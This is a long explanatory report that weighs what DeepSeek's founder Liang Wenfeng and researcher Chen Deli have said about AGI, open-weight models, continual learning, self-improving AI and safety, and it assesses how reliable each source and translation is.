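# What DeepSeek's leaders have said about AGI, open source and AI risk

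## Who has spoken for DeepSeek, and how reliable is the record?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company from Hangzhou, in eastern China. It develops large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, founded it in 2023 and still controls it. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, and its researchers write long technical papers on how they built them, but the company has published very little about why it builds them. The record on that question from May 2023 to December 2026 consists of two interviews, one conference panel, one leaked transcript and one policy document.

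### A hedge fund's side project

Liang, born in 1985, began trading with two university classmates during the global financial crisis, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). In 2015 he co-founded High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which trades on mathematical models rather than analysts' judgement. The fund had reached 100 billion yuan by 2021, according to Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an English translation of the first of Liang's two interviews. High-Flyer's founders had not worked at American or European funds, unlike those of nearly all of China's other top quantitative funds.

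In 2021 Liang also began buying thousands of Nvidia graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) repeats a business partner's recollection from the Financial Times. The partner described Liang as a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted a cluster of 10,000 chips but could say only that it would change the game, and the partner did not take him seriously. In 2023 Liang set up DeepSeek as an offshoot of High-Flyer's AI research unit.

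Few people outside the field noticed DeepSeek until January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 seemed to come close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost. Fortune (2025) reported that within two weeks DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT to become the top-rated free app on Apple's store. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent.

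DeepSeek turned outside investors away for years, until it closed a first round of about 50 billion yuan in June 2026. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, put the company's value after the investment at about 400 billion yuan (US$59.2 billion). Liang was the largest investor, putting in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, two-fifths of the total. Guiji Guancha Pro (2026), a Chinese technology account, lists Tencent at 10 billion, the battery maker CATL at 5 billion, and NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital at 3 billion each, along with a national AI investment fund. The account's valuation of US$54.3 billion excludes the new money, which explains most of the gap between it and Jiang's.

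A second funding round followed almost at once. According to reports collected on cnyes' *#梁文鋒 新聞*, a page of a Taiwanese financial news site, it began in mid-July, stopped at the end of the month after the investor transcript leaked, and restarted in August. The registry recorded the result in November. DeepSeek raised roughly 100 billion yuan, and Liang's stake fell from 81.65 percent to 67.4 percent. The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator* dates that fall to June, which must be a copying error. The November filing raised the company's registered capital by 21.1 percent, which accounts for the fall (81.65 divided by 1.211 is 67.4) and suggests that Liang bought no new shares in the round.

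Liang put more into the first round than any outsider did, and after both rounds he still owns more than two-thirds of the company. No group of shareholders can outvote him, so his personal view of what DeepSeek is for is about as close to company policy as a founder's can be.

### The two speakers

Liang, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, avoids the press. By January 2025 he had given two interviews, both to Waves, a Chinese business publication that belongs to the news site 36Kr. That count comes from a Reuters profile that Fidelity republished as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*.

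The only other person quoted in this record is Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek. On a panel at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, he warned about what AI could do to society. He has a research title, not an executive one, so it is hard to tell how far he was speaking for the company.

Liang has also attended two meetings with China's leaders. In January 2025 he went to a symposium where Premier Li Qiang, the head of the government, gathered opinions on policy. The state broadcaster CCTV showed him there among academics, officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates. The Fidelity text emphasizes that he was invited to share his views, but all its quotations from him come from the interviews. In February he attended President Xi Jinping's meeting with the heads of private companies. No published text of anything he said at either meeting is known. His attendance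 is good evidence of his standing with the state, but it provides no evidence of his views on AGI.

DeepSeek most likely did not speak at a third official occasion, a UN Security Council meeting on AI. On 22 September 2026, a Reuters article published in The Straits Times as *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say* reported that the company would brief the Council on the risks of AI, though Liang did not plan to attend. The Reuters source warned that the plan could change. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua from the day after the meeting, lists four invited speakers: the scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Xinhua would hardly have left out a Chinese company that had addressed the Council.

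The silence covers purposes and dangers but not engineering. In the same week, Liang was listed with more than 130 co-authors on a new technical paper about the platform DeepSeek uses to train AI agents.

### Three terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Liang names it as DeepSeek's goal, but neither he nor Chen works from a fixed definition, so press definitions vary. Jiang and Ma both describe AI that matches human abilities, whereas Reuters borrowed OpenAI's definition of autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks. The definitions also differ on whether physical work counts, since much of it is economically valuable but not especially intellectual. This difference has begun to matter because Chinese media reported in December 2026 that Liang was recruiting for "embodied" AI, which acts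 in the physical world, as a route to AGI.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it and train it further. *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, reports that people who inspected the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, found it was built on DeepSeek's V3. For a model to be open source in the strict sense, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, also expects the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a comparable system. DeepSeek publishes weights and papers but not its training data, though its speakers and most journalists still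 call its models "open source".

An alignment target is what an AI system is meant to do and for whom, including what it must refuse to do. This is different from capability. Suppose two accountants know the tax code equally well. One works for you, while the other also advises you but gets a commission from a bank on every loan she recommends. You would be foolish to treat their advice alike, even though they are equally skilled. AGI is a claim about capability, whereas the alignment target covers whom the system serves and what it will refuse to do even when they ask. Open weights complicate this because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to serve them instead.

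### The statements

| Date | Speaker | Occasion | Audience | Form of the record | Company confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Liang | First Waves interview | Readers of the Chinese business press | Published interview, with English translation | None separately; Liang gave the interview himself |
| July 2024 | Liang | Second Waves interview | The same | Published interview, with several English translations | None separately; Liang gave the interview himself |
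| January 2025 | Liang | Premier Li Qiang's symposium | Officials, academics, heads of state firms | Television pictures; no known text | Nothing to confirm |
| February 2025 | Liang | President Xi Jinping's meeting with entrepreneurs | State leaders, heads of private firms | News coverage; no known text | Nothing to confirm |
| 7 November 2025 | Chen | Panel at the World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | Conference audience and press | Quotations in news agency reports | No company text known |
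| May 2026 | Liang | Online meeting of about four hours | Prospective investors | Transcript, leaked in July 2026 | No |
| December 2026 | DeepSeek | Summary of its policy on systemic risk | The public | Document on the company's website | Yes; DeepSeek published it |

### How much weight each record can bear

The policy document is the most reliable of these sources for what DeepSeek has publicly committed to. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a Chinese technology site's report of 3 December, traces it to the "transparency centre" on DeepSeek's own website, so the words are clearly DeepSeek's. But the document's Chinese title calls it a summary (摘要), and it deals with managing risk and releasing models, so it is a poor guide to what anyone there believes about the purpose of AI.

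The Waves interviews are better evidence of what Liang believes. He talked at length about motives, knowing that the journalists would print his answers. But the interviews are old. He gave the first before DeepSeek had released any model and the second half a year before R1, when the company had no outside shareholders and far less power to do harm.

Chen spoke on a public stage with reporters present, so the remarks are unlikely to have been invented outright. But only a few sentences survive, which news agency journalists chose and translated. Those journalists had good reason to pick alarming ones, and reporters with only a few hundred words tend to cut a speaker's caveats first.

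The investor transcript is the longest record and the least reliable. The copy on Gelonghui, a Chinese investment site, opens with a notice that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. But the meeting itself and its general message are well supported. Jiang described the meeting on 18 June, five weeks before the text spread, and quoted a source who said its message was that DeepSeek wanted to do whatever would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. On the same day, Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed*, wrote of a "four-hour meeting" already famous among investors.

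The exact wording is less reliable. Yicai, the state-owned outlet whose report Reuters passed on through The Standard, worked from a "transcript". ChinaTalk's newsletter *The DeepSeek Thesis* calls the same material "minutes", which would normally mean condensed notes. The Gelonghui copy is labelled "complete version", which suggests that incomplete ones are circulating. A theme that Liang returns to throughout the four hours, and that also appears in the June reports, deserves a fair amount of trust, much more than a single striking phrase does.

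DeepSeek's failure to disown the text is only weak evidence that it is genuine, because the company leaves most questions unanswered. It did not respond when Reuters asked for an interview in January 2025, or when Bloomberg asked about Liang's fortune in November 2026. DeepSeek's pause in fundraising within days of the leak is stronger evidence that real material got out, though it doesn't show that any particular sentence is genuine.

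### What translation does to the record

Nearly all of this material was originally in Chinese, and most readers abroad read it in English, where translation can introduce serious errors. For example, 36Kr's English page gives the size of the June 2026 funding round as 500 billion yuan. The Chinese figure is 500亿元, or 50 billion yuan, because 亿 means one hundred million. A bilingual version of Guiji Guancha Pro's article shows the two figures side by side. The English figure also can't be right because it is more than the whole company was worth after the round.

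Readers can't check a mistranslated sentence this way. In the July 2024 interview, Liang explained why DeepSeek publishes its models. In the Reuters version, he calls open source "like a cultural practice, rather than a business practice". In the version that Ma quotes, it is "cultural, not just commercial". Only the second implies that DeepSeek publishes its models partly for business reasons. Both sentences are fluent and plausible, and both have circulated under Liang's name since January 2025. Anyone who wants to know whether DeepSeek would go on giving models away at a commercial loss has to read the original Chinese.

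## What did DeepSeek say it was aiming at in 2023 and 2024?

In May 2023 Liang told Waves that DeepSeek was going to build AGI, and in July 2024 he called it the company's destination. In 2023 he gave mostly curiosity as the reason, but by 2024 he was talking at least as much about China's place in technology. The Chinese text of both interviews is public, so readers of Chinese can check the English translations.

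### Why would a hedge fund build AGI?

Waves opened the 2023 interview by asking Liang why High-Flyer, a trading firm, was building large models. Liang answered that the models had no direct connection with trading, but that many of High-Flyer's core staff came from AI. He said they had tried several fields before settling on finance, which was complex enough to suit them, and that AGI was perhaps the next of the hardest problems. His team, he said, was asking how to build AGI, not why.

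Difficulty attracts good engineers, but it doesn't explain why the work is worth doing. When Waves asked why DeepSeek wanted to do only "research and exploration", Liang said the reason was curiosity, and he explained High-Flyer's chips the same way. The fund had gone from one graphics card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and about 10,000 in 2021, and its second computing cluster alone cost 1 billion yuan. Liang said trading needs only a few cards, and he compared the purchase to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and people in the house are eager to play.

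There are good reasons to believe him. High-Flyer bought the 10,000 chips more than a year before ChatGPT came out, when few people saw the point. Liang also told Waves that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for basic research, because the returns are too low, and that the venture capitalists he had met wanted products and a way to cash out. High-Flyer would pay instead, and if its research budget ran short, he could redirect some of the several hundred million yuan that the fund gave to charity each year. Since he was willing to use charity money for AGI, he probably doesn't think of it as an ordinary investment.

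However, Liang was hiring, and he said in the same interview that DeepSeek needed more people and looked for passion and solid basic skills. Curiosity appeals to young researchers who could earn more elsewhere, so he may have stressed it to recruit them, even if he was sincere.

Even sincere curiosity doesn't settle much about the goal. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can think has the answer once one does, but their curiosity doesn't help them decide whom the machine should work for.

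The English translation also understates the scale of the gamble. Waves' Chinese introduction puts the cost of entry at US$50 million and a single training run at more than US$10 million. The translation gives both figures in yuan, which makes them about one-seventh as large. It also gives 1 billion yuan as the value below which companies would struggle to keep up, instead of US$10 billion, which is roughly seventy times as much.

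### Is thinking made of language?

Liang was curious whether human intelligence is essentially language. He told Waves that it may be, and that what people experience as thinking may be a process of weaving language in the head. If so, human-like AI could emerge from a large language model, which learns by predicting the next word of a text.

Liang hedged every step of this. The Chinese word 可能, "may" or "perhaps", occurs four times in the passage. The translation omits one of them, so "you're actually weaving language in your head" reads as a flat assertion. Liang called the idea a conjecture, and when Waves asked what excited him most about the project, he said finding out whether the conjecture was true.

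The premise is doubtful. Some people who lose nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and solve logic puzzles, which would be strange if thinking consisted of language. But the conclusion could still be true even if the premise is false. People write down much of what they work out without language, and a program that predicts their writing well enough has to reproduce some of that thinking.

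The premise matters more for how far text alone can take a model. If thought is language, text should be enough, but if people also think in ways they rarely put into words, as when they judge whether a shelf will hold a row of books, a model would need some other kind of experience as well. Liang wasn't relying on text alone even in 2023, when he called language models "probably a necessary step" towards AGI and said that models with vision would follow.

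The passage also comes closer than any other to a definition of AGI. Waves' introduction describes DeepSeek's goal as AI at a truly human *level*, whereas Liang spoke of AI that is *like* a human (类人) and treated this as equivalent to AGI. The two can differ, since a chess program can beat every human player without playing like one. A human-like system might share people's motives as well as their abilities, which would be directly relevant to its alignment target, but Liang didn't say whether he meant that.

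### Research before products

In 2023 Liang ruled out building applications or industry-specific models, such as one for finance. A year later, Waves described DeepSeek as the only one of China's seven large-model start-ups without a consumer product.

In 2024 he argued that a company that wants an application can copy the design of Llama, Meta's model family, and release a product quickly, but a company that wants AGI and has limited computing power needs a better design. He estimated that the best Chinese models needed about twice the computing power of the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their structure and training methods were weaker. He estimated that they also needed about twice the training data. Since the computing power used in training grows roughly in proportion to the data, the two gaps multiply, and a Chinese developer needed about four times as much computing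 power.

Liang didn't explain how he arrived at these estimates. The translation of the Waves interview also makes his comparison unclear with the phrase "the best domestic or foreign level". ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, another full translation of the 2024 interview, correctly shows that he was comparing the best Chinese work with the best foreign work.

DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, is an example of the research Liang meant. Its designers changed "attention", the mechanism a model uses to relate the words in a text to one another, so that it needs only 5 to 13 percent of the usual memory. A young researcher had the idea, and a team spent several months making it work. DeepSeek then charged 1 yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about one-seventieth the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies cut their own prices in response. Liang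 said he hadn't meant to start a price war and that providing cloud services was not his main goal.

DeepSeek also saves computing power by running only part of a model at a time, a design called mixture of experts. V3, which DeepSeek (2024) announced that December, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

Liang told Waves that DeepSeek could build applications if it needed to, but that research would always come first. Six months later, DeepSeek had the top free app on Apple's App Store. This was compatible with what he had said, but it gave DeepSeek a very large number of ordinary users, whom the 2024 plan had left to other companies.

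### Three bets

When Waves asked for a roadmap to AGI in 2024, Liang said that even people inside DeepSeek disagreed about it, but that the company had bet on three directions: mathematics and code, multimodality (handling images, sound and other inputs as well as text), and natural language itself.

He explained the bet on mathematics and code most fully. He called them a natural testing ground for AGI because, like Go, they are closed systems where results can be checked, so a model might become highly intelligent by teaching itself.

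Suppose a developer asks a model to write a program that sorts lists of names. A computer can run the program on a thousand lists and count how many come out in the right order, without anyone reading the code. The developer can collect many attempts, adjust the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely, and repeat this for as long as the computing power lasts. The same approach works for mathematics problems with known answers, and for Go, where the rules determine who has won and a program can improve by playing millions of games against itself.

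DeepSeek trained R1 largely in this way, so the approach worked within six months, at least for problems with answers that a computer can check. Liang was hoping for general intelligence, not a narrow skill like that of Go programs, which play better than any human but can't do anything else. For mathematics and code to lead to general intelligence, what a model learns from them has to carry over to work that no program can score, such as advising someone on whether to leave a job, and Liang didn't say why it would.

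Automatic checks have another limit that matters for the alignment target. A developer can use them to find out whether an answer is right, but not whose interests the model would serve when interests conflict, because a task such as sorting a list correctly is the same whoever asked for it.

Liang was more tentative about multimodality. He said that perhaps AGI would also have to learn by taking part in the real human world. The translation of the Waves interview attaches his "perhaps" to the wrong part of the sentence, which makes real-world learning sound like an established requirement. ChinaTalk uses "might", which preserves his doubt.

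In 2024 Liang gave no reason for pursuing natural language. The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025) adds one, that language is "fundamental to human-like intelligence", but those words are not in the Chinese text. A reader of that version would think Liang had repeated his 2023 conjecture. If anything, he had moved away from it, since a mind that needs experience of the physical world is probably doing more than weaving sentences.

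### Two, five or ten years

Liang told Waves in July 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years, but that it would arrive "in our lifetime". That puts it anywhere from 2026 to 2034, a range too wide to be much of a forecast. His only firm claim was that it would come within a lifetime, and as he was still in his thirties, he could have meant that and still planned for another forty years of work.

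Liang gave no argument for any of the three dates. He came closest when asked whether progress was slowing, since OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. He said that he was fairly optimistic, that the industry was moving as expected, and that OpenAI was not a god and couldn't always be out in front. He had done well with a more modest prediction in 2023, that large companies and start-ups alike would have their own language models by the following year. But that was much easier to predict than AGI, because it was about other firms catching up with something that already existed.

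In May 2026, two months before the earliest date he had given for AGI, Liang still described it as a long-term aim that came ahead of maximising profit, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

### Inventing instead of following

In 2024 Waves asked Liang why DeepSeek did only research when most Chinese companies wanted products as well. He said that during thirty years of information technology, Chinese companies had let others invent things and then made money from applications. They had come to take Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, for granted, expecting better hardware every eighteen months without working for it. They were now treating scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as developers add data and computing power, in the same way. Liang said these improvements came from generations of engineers in a technical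 community led by the West, and that as China's economy grew, the country ought to contribute instead of free riding.

Liang also thought China would never catch up with American AI by imitating it. He said the real gap was between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years people often cited. Nvidia's lead, he said, depends on a community of companies and engineers who can see the next generation of technology coming, while Chinese chipmakers struggle because they get their information second-hand. China therefore needed someone at the frontier. He thought Chinese companies had enough money, given the profits of ByteDance and Tencent, but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organize talented people. DeepSeek's own problem, he said, was the ban on exporting advanced chips to China.

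In the 2024 interview, Liang presented AGI as benefiting Chinese technology as a whole, an idea the 2023 interview hardly mentions. His main remark about China in 2023 was that it had enough good recruits. The change may be partly due to the questions, because the 2024 interviewer kept asking why Chinese companies copy. Still, Liang brought up the benefit to China when Waves had asked him about DeepSeek's own strategy, which suggests that it mattered to him.

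Liang's argument about originality supports working at the frontier better than it supports building AGI. It would apply equally well to a Chinese company inventing new chips or batteries. DeepSeek wanted to find new methods for reaching a goal that an American company had already set. In 2023 Liang said that OpenAI had shown the way and that everyone was working from published papers and code.

OpenAI's founders had warned since 2015 that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it badly. Liang took up the goal of building human-level AI in these interviews but didn't mention the warning.

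### What does "longtermism" mean here?

DeepSeek's own statements were much shorter. In the introduction to its translation, ChinaTalk pointed out that the company's mission statement did not mention safety, competition or the stakes for humanity, only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity". The mission statement matches what Liang said in 2023 almost exactly.

By the end of 2024 DeepSeek was describing its aim differently. When it announced V3 on 26 December, it wrote "Open-source spirit + Longtermism to inclusive AGI" and called its mission unwavering. Its technical papers use similar language. The first, from January 2024, has "longtermism" in its title, and by December the papers mentioned open models and longtermism together with a steady approach to AGI.

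In English, longtermism is also the name of an ethical doctrine. Its supporters hold that improving the far future is one of today's most important moral tasks, since most people who will ever live may not have been born yet. Many of them worry about AI because a catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent all those later lives. A company that adopted the doctrine while trying to build AGI would need to explain in detail how it meant to avoid such a catastrophe.

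In the abstract of its January paper, DeepSeek wrote of a "long-term perspective" on developing open models, by which it almost certainly meant patience. The Chinese term, 长期主义, is common in business, where it means investing for distant returns instead of quick ones. The V3 announcement covers speed, price and the closing gap between open and closed models, and doesn't mention future generations. Liang doesn't use the term in either interview, but he makes the same point several times. He told Waves that experience matters less in a recruit if one looks far ahead, and that the most profitable American companies had built up their technology over a long time before it made money.

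"Inclusive" most likely translates 普惠, the word Liang used in July 2024 when he said that AI should be something everyone can afford. Chinese officials and banks also use it in their term for "inclusive finance", which means financial services for people whom banks usually neglect. An inclusive AGI in this sense is one that many people can use, whether or not they have any say in how it behaves.

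### Safety, jobs and who should benefit

The interviews are long and cover money, chips, hiring, prices, competitors and office culture in detail, but they cover AI's effects on people much less.

| Subject | Liang in May 2023 | Liang in July 2024 | Did the interviewer ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, misuse or catastrophe | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Keeping control of advanced AI | Nothing | Nothing | No |
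| Alignment | Nothing | DeepSeek studies how to make models "more human-like"; no explanation | No |
| Jobs | Nothing about AI's effect on them | Even the chance to drive a taxi may be gone | No |
| Who should benefit | More people, and even small apps, should have large models at low cost, without a monopoly | AI should be affordable for everyone; what matters is whether society becomes more efficient | Only indirectly, through questions on business models, pricing and competition |

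Liang's remark about human-like models could refer to alignment, since developers often train models on people's judgements of which answers are better, and someone might describe the result as more human. It could equally refer to style or ability. The China Academy's translation, "human-like reasoning", points to ability, but there is nothing about reasoning in the Chinese sentence.

The taxi remark comes at the end of the 2024 interview, when Liang was describing his childhood in Guangdong. In the 1990s, parents used to tell his father, a primary school teacher, that education was useless because money was so easy to make. Liang said that money was now hard to make and even driving a taxi might no longer be an option, so people would come to respect serious technical work. He may have been thinking of driverless cars, but he didn't mention them and his conclusion was optimistic, so the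 remark hardly counts as a warning about automation.

Liang said more about who should benefit. In 2023 he objected to a few people and companies controlling the technology, and in 2024 he imagined specialist firms supplying basic models that many others would build on to meet society's varied needs. Both remarks are about access and belong with his reasons for publishing DeepSeek's models. He also judged whether a business was worth pursuing by whether it ultimately makes society run more efficiently. He was explaining how he thinks about competition, so it would be unfair to treat this test as a complete theory of what AI is for, but it leaves open who should benefit. If a company replaces half its staff with software and produces as much as before, it has become more efficient, but the people it dismissed may be much worse off. Liang never said how he would weigh the gain in efficiency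 against the harm to those people.

In the interviews, Liang came closest to discussing control when he talked about managing researchers, whom he wanted to control as little as possible. In 2023 he said that High-Flyer had no written company culture because anything written down gets in the way of innovation. In 2024 he said that anyone at DeepSeek with an idea could use chips from the training cluster at any time without approval. This was probably a sensible way for a small laboratory to work while catching up with its rivals, but Liang didn't mention any separate review for dangerous experiments.

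Waves had several chances to ask Liang about safety. A week before it published the first interview, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told American senators that his worst fear was that the AI industry would cause significant harm to the world. The second interview quotes Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with others who had left OpenAI largely over safety, but it quotes only his praise of DeepSeek's staff. Waves also asked whether DeepSeek would stop publishing its models, as OpenAI had done, but didn't mention safety, one of the reasons OpenAI had given. Because Liang wasn't asked about safety, his silence on it is weak evidence about his private views.

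Waves called Liang Wenfeng one of the few people in Chinese technology who put right and wrong before profit and loss. The examples that follow in the interview are about original research and quick money, and the interviewer never asked what would be right or wrong for an AGI to do.

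## What did Liang tell investors in 2026 about the road to AGI?

In May 2026, Liang talked to prospective investors for about four hours. He listed, in order, the steps between today's models and AGI, which he hadn't done in his interviews with Waves. The next step, he said, was continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from experience after its developers have finished training it. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to make this work. A model that could do it might then develop its own next version, which he called self-iteration, and robots would come last.

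### One leak, several versions

OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*, a news brief, dates the talk to 20 May. The Chinese transcript is consistent with that date, since Liang says in it that DeepSeek's latest release came at the end of April and the next will probably come at the end of June.

A PDF of the talk spread across the Chinese internet in the week of 20 July. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, translated thirteen questions and answers from it the next day. Tencent Tech, a news outlet owned by one of DeepSeek's largest investors, sorted 118 of Liang's remarks by topic. Wu (2026) translated those remarks into English and commented on each in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*. Guiji Guancha Pro published another version on 23 July and described it as a lightly edited record of more than three hours of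 talk.

The news coverage mostly rests on the same leak, so it is weaker confirmation than its volume suggests. Yicai worked from a transcript, and Reuters relayed its report, which The Standard carried. Feng (2026) relied on the leaked text in *Low profile, high AI ambition* for the South China Morning Post and noted that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. Fan and Li (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified the posts and that DeepSeek had not immediately responded to questions.

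However, people familiar with the second funding round told Fan and Li that DeepSeek had suspended it partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors. This is some evidence that the remarks are real. A forgery could have angered him just as much, but denying it would have been easier than suspending the round. Tencent's own news outlet also published the remarks, which adds some support because Tencent was in a good position to find out whether Liang had made them.

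The text contains errors, and many look like speech-recognition mistakes. One investor asks about catching up with "MILES" and "office". The Low Down explains "MILES" as DeepSeek's own training software, but that doesn't fit a question about catching up. The investor more likely meant Mythos and Opus, two models from the American company Anthropic, and another investor asks about an "O4.7", which looks like Opus 4.7. If so, Liang was saying that DeepSeek was fairly certain to match Opus, while matching Mythos was only a goal. Wu also noticed that Tencent's text has Liang defending "not open-sourcing", which contradicts everything else he says. The longest Chinese version has no "not" there.

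### From language models to agents

Liang described AI's progress as a ladder on which each rung depends on the one below, with the language model at the bottom. He said a model with complete background information and instructions already does better than a person, but in practice nobody can supply all of that. If you ask a colleague to fetch Xiao Wang, she knows who you mean, but you would have to tell a model who he is, what job he does, where to find him and what to be careful about when approaching him.

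Liang described chain of thought, R1's method of working in steps, as the 2025 stage on the road to AGI. He said it had taken models past the best humans at olympiad mathematics and programming, but had then reached its limit without producing AGI.

Agents were the step toward AGI for 2026. An agent is a model that acts as well as answers. It can open files, run programs and check the results, and it uses chain of thought to decide what to do next. Liang expected agents to reach a limit too. They would solve every problem the method could solve but still be unable to replace an employee.

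All three of these steps already existed when Liang spoke, and it is easy to see a progression in hindsight. The history gives some support to his idea that each method eventually reaches its limits, but it doesn't show that continual learning comes next.

### Learning on the job

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. If a user corrects an agent on Monday, it may well repeat the mistake on Tuesday unless someone saves the correction and shows it to the agent again. Liang wanted a model that learns over a long period, as people do, without another heavy round of training. He compared it to a new employee who spends two months getting to know a company and can then act on a half-finished instruction.

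Liang said that an AI that could spend two months learning in this way could replace 天下的人. Wu translates this literally as "everyone under heaven", which sounds grander than the original because 天下 is an ordinary Chinese expression for the whole world. It is still an enormous claim, and Liang's own roadmap contradicts it. He said that AI would need a body before it could do housework or look after old people, and he put robots two steps later. Continual learning would therefore let AI replace, at most, people who work at computers.

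Even that may be too strong. Wu objects that a single technical advance doesn't make jobs disappear. Companies would first hand over tasks where results are easy to check and mistakes are easy to undo, while people would keep making the risky decisions and bear final responsibility. A model that learns at work can also learn the wrong things, or mix up what it has learned from different customers. Liang discussed none of this with the investors, and he didn't say what would happen to the people AI replaced.

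In The Low Down's translation, Liang says that nobody in the world has found a method that really works, and that DeepSeek has many promising ideas but hasn't made any of them work. He expected the answer to combine many technologies. When an investor asked for a timeline, he didn't give one. He was sure that a way existed, but gave no argument for it.

These admissions are among the more believable parts of the transcript, because Liang was talking to investors who were deciding whether to fund him and had a strong incentive to exaggerate his progress on the step that everything else depended on.

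Research on continual learning used few chips, and nobody worked on it full time. Liang called it a lucky dip that anyone at DeepSeek could try. He said about half of the core researchers were labelling data, or preparing and marking examples for models to learn from. Continual learning is supposed to reduce this kind of manual work.

### AI that develops its own successor

Liang thought that continual learning might lead to a "singularity", the point at which AI starts improving itself and progress becomes faster than anything people have seen. He said the model would be able to do everything a human can, so it could do research and develop its own next version.

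Liang was certain that someone would solve continual learning but much less certain about what would follow. In the Chinese transcript, he used 可能 ("may") in the sentence about reaching a singularity, and he went on to call the whole sequence a guess (推测). ChinaTalk sums up his thesis as an inevitable causal link between automated learning and general intelligence, which is too strong for what he said about self-iteration.

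Later in the meeting, Liang came closer to defining AGI than he had in either Waves interview. In the Chinese transcript, he refers to "our definition of AGI, or what we hope AGI can do", and says that, leaving robots aside, it can help him produce the next version of the model. Both English translations mention what DeepSeek hopes AGI can do but omit the word "definition". Wu's translation keeps "help", but The Low Down's omits it, so AGI seems to produce the next version alone.

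It would be strange to hold Liang to this definition. A program that was brilliant at developing AI models but useless at law or teaching would meet it, though few people would call that program general. Liang had told the investors earlier that definitions differ and that this needn't stop DeepSeek from pursuing AGI. But this definition shows that he most wanted AGI to build better AI.

The step from continual learning to self-iteration has gaps. Wu points out that remembering experience is different from coming up with a research question worth asking, and that a program can write the code for an experiment without being able to tell what a good result would be. Liang touched on the first problem in the longest Chinese version, where he said that the problem after continual learning is getting a model to ask its own questions. He didn't explain how DeepSeek would do that.

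One investor asked whether taste and intuition would still matter in research once AI could improve itself. Liang replied that AI already had both, and that its taste was fine if you asked it to write an essay. This is a weak argument, because a reader can judge an essay in ten minutes, while a researcher who picks the wrong problem may not find out for two years.

Another investor asked whether a model that learns from human data could exceed human knowledge. Liang pointed to AlphaGo, the Go program that played a move no human had seen. He added that AI might have a ceiling, but nobody could see it yet. Go, like the mathematics and code he discussed in 2024, is a field where a computer can check the result.

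### Robots last

Liang described robots, or embodied AI, as the highest stage and probably the endpoint for DeepSeek. He said that ordinary people eat, dress, travel and enjoy themselves, none of which requires a computer. AI would therefore need a body to do much of the work they want done.

He put robots last because that order would mean the least work for his company. He said that starting with robots would be a long and exhausting job for DeepSeek's staff, whereas after self-iteration the models could do most of it. He listed not having to work overtime as an advantage of the roadmap. This is a sensible reason for DeepSeek to wait, but it doesn't show that intelligence can develop fully without a body. Software also can't do all the testing, since a machine that lifts an elderly person out of bed has to be tested in real bedrooms.

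A likely transcription error makes the order harder to follow. In both translations, Liang says that continual learning would make *general* intelligence easy, although The Low Down drops the "may" that Wu keeps. He was answering an investor who had asked whether DeepSeek would "also" build general intelligence afterwards, an odd question for a company whose stated goal is AGI. His answer, that building it by hand would be tiring, bitter work, closely matches what he had said earlier about robots. The Chinese terms for general intelligence (通用智能) and embodied intelligence (具身智能) share two of their four characters, and he was probably talking about robots. If so, he didn't tell the investors that AGI would follow easily from continual learning.

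### Useful to DeepSeek first

Liang told the investors that a new DeepSeek model should be useful to DeepSeek before anyone else. The company's developers would then finish the next version sooner, which he considered the fastest way to AGI. He called this an odd way to think but said many of his colleagues shared it. He said the models weren't working on their own yet but were already very useful alongside people.

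This explains why Liang wanted DeepSeek to build a coding agent before agents for finance or medicine. He said that a model his own staff found useful would probably be useful to others too. Outside users don't always want the same things as DeepSeek's staff, though. Liang said hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, harmed users and could be reduced, but he called it a product problem and not a priority. An engineer who gets a made-up function name finds out when the program fails to run, but a patient who gets a made-up dose may not find out until it has done harm.

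An investor asked whether AGI would come gradually, without a critical point. In The Low Down's version, Liang agrees there is no critical point but says progress is non-linear, because AI can speed up AI research. The remarks Wu translated leave out the question and begin with the acceleration. In that version, Liang's point about gradual change appears in an earlier item, where he says the singularity isn't really a singularity.

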